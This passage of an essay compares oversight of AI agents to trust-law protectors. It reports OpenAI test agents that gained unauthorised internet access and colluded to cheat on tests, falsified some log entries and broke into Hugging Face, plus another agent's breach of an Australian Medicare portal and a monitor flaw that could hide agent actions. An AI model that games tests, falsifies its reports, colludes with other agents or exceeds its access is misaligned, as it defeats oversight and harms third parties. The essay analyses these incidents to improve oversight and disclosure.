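The other difficulty is the volume of material to check. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, investigated with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. A person who spent 10 seconds on each would need about 194 hours, or 24 working days, to look through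 them all.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 very long transcripts of individual agents' actions. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". Human review on this scale therefore depends partly on AI, which may share the blind spots of the agents under review.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of those the investigators evaluated, although all the falsification they saw was small in scale. An overseer who checks an agent only against its own log would miss such entries.

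Periodic review can also come too late. The agents' main exchange of messages began on the evening of Wednesday, July 8, and the attack on Hugging Face began on Saturday, July 11. A relative who read the log every Sunday would have found out the day after the attack began. Her review could still limit the damage and help prevent a repeat, but only a limit that works without her, such as Martin's monthly cap, can stop a fast series of actions.

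People did better when they examined the safeguards instead of each action. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11 for a pilot review of the system that monitors its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

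Two people found these flaws in three weeks, though they could not have read every action of every agent. Martin's niece could run a similar test on a small scale. Once a month, she could ask the agent to buy something for $250 without her approval and see whether the payment service enforces his $200 limit. This would take a few minutes and test the protection for all his purchases.

### Separate agents on shared equipment

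A company could copy the structure of a directed trust by letting one agent propose payments and another approve them. In a trust, the division works because the trust company and the investment director are separate parties who risk a lawsuit if they conspire. Software agents can't be sued, so the division depends on technical barriers between them.

Those barriers failed in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between its agents, Cybersecurity Dive reports, but the agents gained both through the company's research infrastructure. According to METR, many of the agents that looked for a way around the rules had received impossible tasks by mistake. They pooled what they learned, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some risked failing their own task to produce information for the group. They used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO"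 to coordinate. A veto protects a principal only if its holder is trying to serve the principal, and these agents were trying to cheat on the test OpenAI had set them.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. The other 500 were probably not dissenters, because METR describes the 700 as the vast majority of agents using the message board at the time. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never took part in the exchange. METR analyzed only those that did, so its findings cannot show whether the other agents were stopped by the barriers or never tried to get through.

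The incident is weak evidence of how an agent appointed as overseer would behave, because nobody had asked these agents to check one another, and they all worked for one developer on tasks that involved breaking into software. It does show that agents on shared equipment may have more contact than their operator believes. If Martin's buying agent and approving agent both run on one provider's servers, their separation depends on how well that provider isolates them.

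OpenAI responded by creating more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and tightening its alignment requirements, which concern whether a model does what its developers intend. These measures are sensible, but an outsider cannot easily check them. Leaving the final approval to Martin's bank would be safer, because the bank runs its own systems and answers to him under its own contract.

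### Whether the overseer hears about it

An overseer can act only on what she learns, and an incident in Australia gives an unusually exact record of how long that can take. An OpenAI agent on an internal test was looking for information about public medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read some files that were not public. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament allowed Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* to set out the dates:

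| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team documented the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff saw the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirmed the flaw, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline | 88 |
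| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard | 92 |

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. But the portal stayed vulnerable for 88 days, and someone else could have found the same flaw in that time.

The incident went undetected for the first 54 days. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that the Australian government had noticed it. OpenAI's own review therefore worked, though slowly, and without it the government might never have known.

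The next 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI already had a record of the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. By September 18, OpenAI was promising to disclose incidents publicly within 6 business days if they were ready and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation, according to press reports that a government adviser cited. Twelve business days from August 12 would have been August 28, almost two weeks before the email.

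The government took another nine days to tell its own AI Safety Institute about the breach. The agency's security chief told the minister's office that his staff had focused on verifying and fixing the flaw. He also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement, so the public depended on two organizations that both had reasons to delay disclosure.

Trust law often relieves a trustee of any duty to warn about someone else's mistakes, but that rule would not excuse OpenAI here, because its own agent caused the problem. A contract for Martin's agent could require the provider to notify both him and his overseer within 72 hours of learning that the agent had exceeded its limits, at an address that someone checks every day. The deadline should run from discovery, not from the end of the investigation.

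The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would preferably conduct these investigations, or at least review them. The proposal would help with reporting delays, but companies can only log the incidents they detect.

### Outside checks on AI developers

A family that buys an agent cannot inspect the company that built it. Three arrangements give someone else part of that job, and each resembles a different protector's power:

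| Check | Who chooses the overseer | Closest power in a trust | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company | The company | Information | They cannot stop a release |
| White House accord of September 2026 | The company | Information, with a board committee to follow up | No legal penalty for ignoring it |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its existing trustees | Appointing and removing directors | A large majority of shareholders can change its powers |

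#### Embedded evaluators

The case for embedding evaluators is that they can catch problems earlier in development. Outside testers used to examine mostly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Apollo sells evaluation services and wanted this role, but the argument is sound, because the agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them internally.

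Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) describes giving METR's team access much like an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company equipment, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. It also reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted information.

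These terms are better than those of OpenAI's summer pilot, in which the company received a 61-page report, the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. But METR has the top level of access at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

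OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Independence is the harder problem, as it is for a professional protector who relies on trust companies for referrals. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its August investigation, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. METR also depends on good relations with the companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators again. In its report, METR acknowledges that this pressure affected its judgment calls in drafting and redacting, but it stands by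 its conclusions.

Earlier work had the same weakness. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information, but they also approved which of that information METR could disclose. Evaluators would be freer to criticize a company if a body funded by all the developers assigned them to it, because no single company could then decline to invite them back.

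Evaluators also need someone to act on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A protector who can read the accounts but cannot refuse consent or dismiss anyone is similarly limited.

#### The White House accord

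The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29 is meant to connect findings to decisions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers. The company sets controls on its models, an internal team checks whether they work, an external auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent board committee receives both reports and must make sure the company fixes any problems. As written, this is better than the Calder trust, where nobody had to send the protector the accounts.

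The layers are less independent than they appear. The company employs the internal team and chooses the auditor, and the committee's members are its own directors. If all of them rely on the same internal data, an error in the data will pass through every layer, as it would with two correlated reviewers. The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord adds no regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". A beneficiary can take a trustee to court, but the accord gives customers and the public no equivalent right.

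#### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, is the only one of the three that is a trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing part of the board, eventually a majority, and they choose their own successors. Electing directors gives them power over the people who run the company, much like a protector's power to replace a trustee, so they can influence decisions that evaluators can only report on.

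It is also a slow and blunt power. Trustees who disagreed with the release of one model could change the directors, but the model might be in use long before new directors took office. Like the protector in the Calder trust, the trustees need information to know when to act, and reports from embedded evaluators could supply it. The trust deals with the problem of overseers who never leave by letting a large enough majority of shareholders amend it without the trustees' consent. That guards against trustees who misuse their position, but it also lets the investors whom the trust was meant to balance weaken it.
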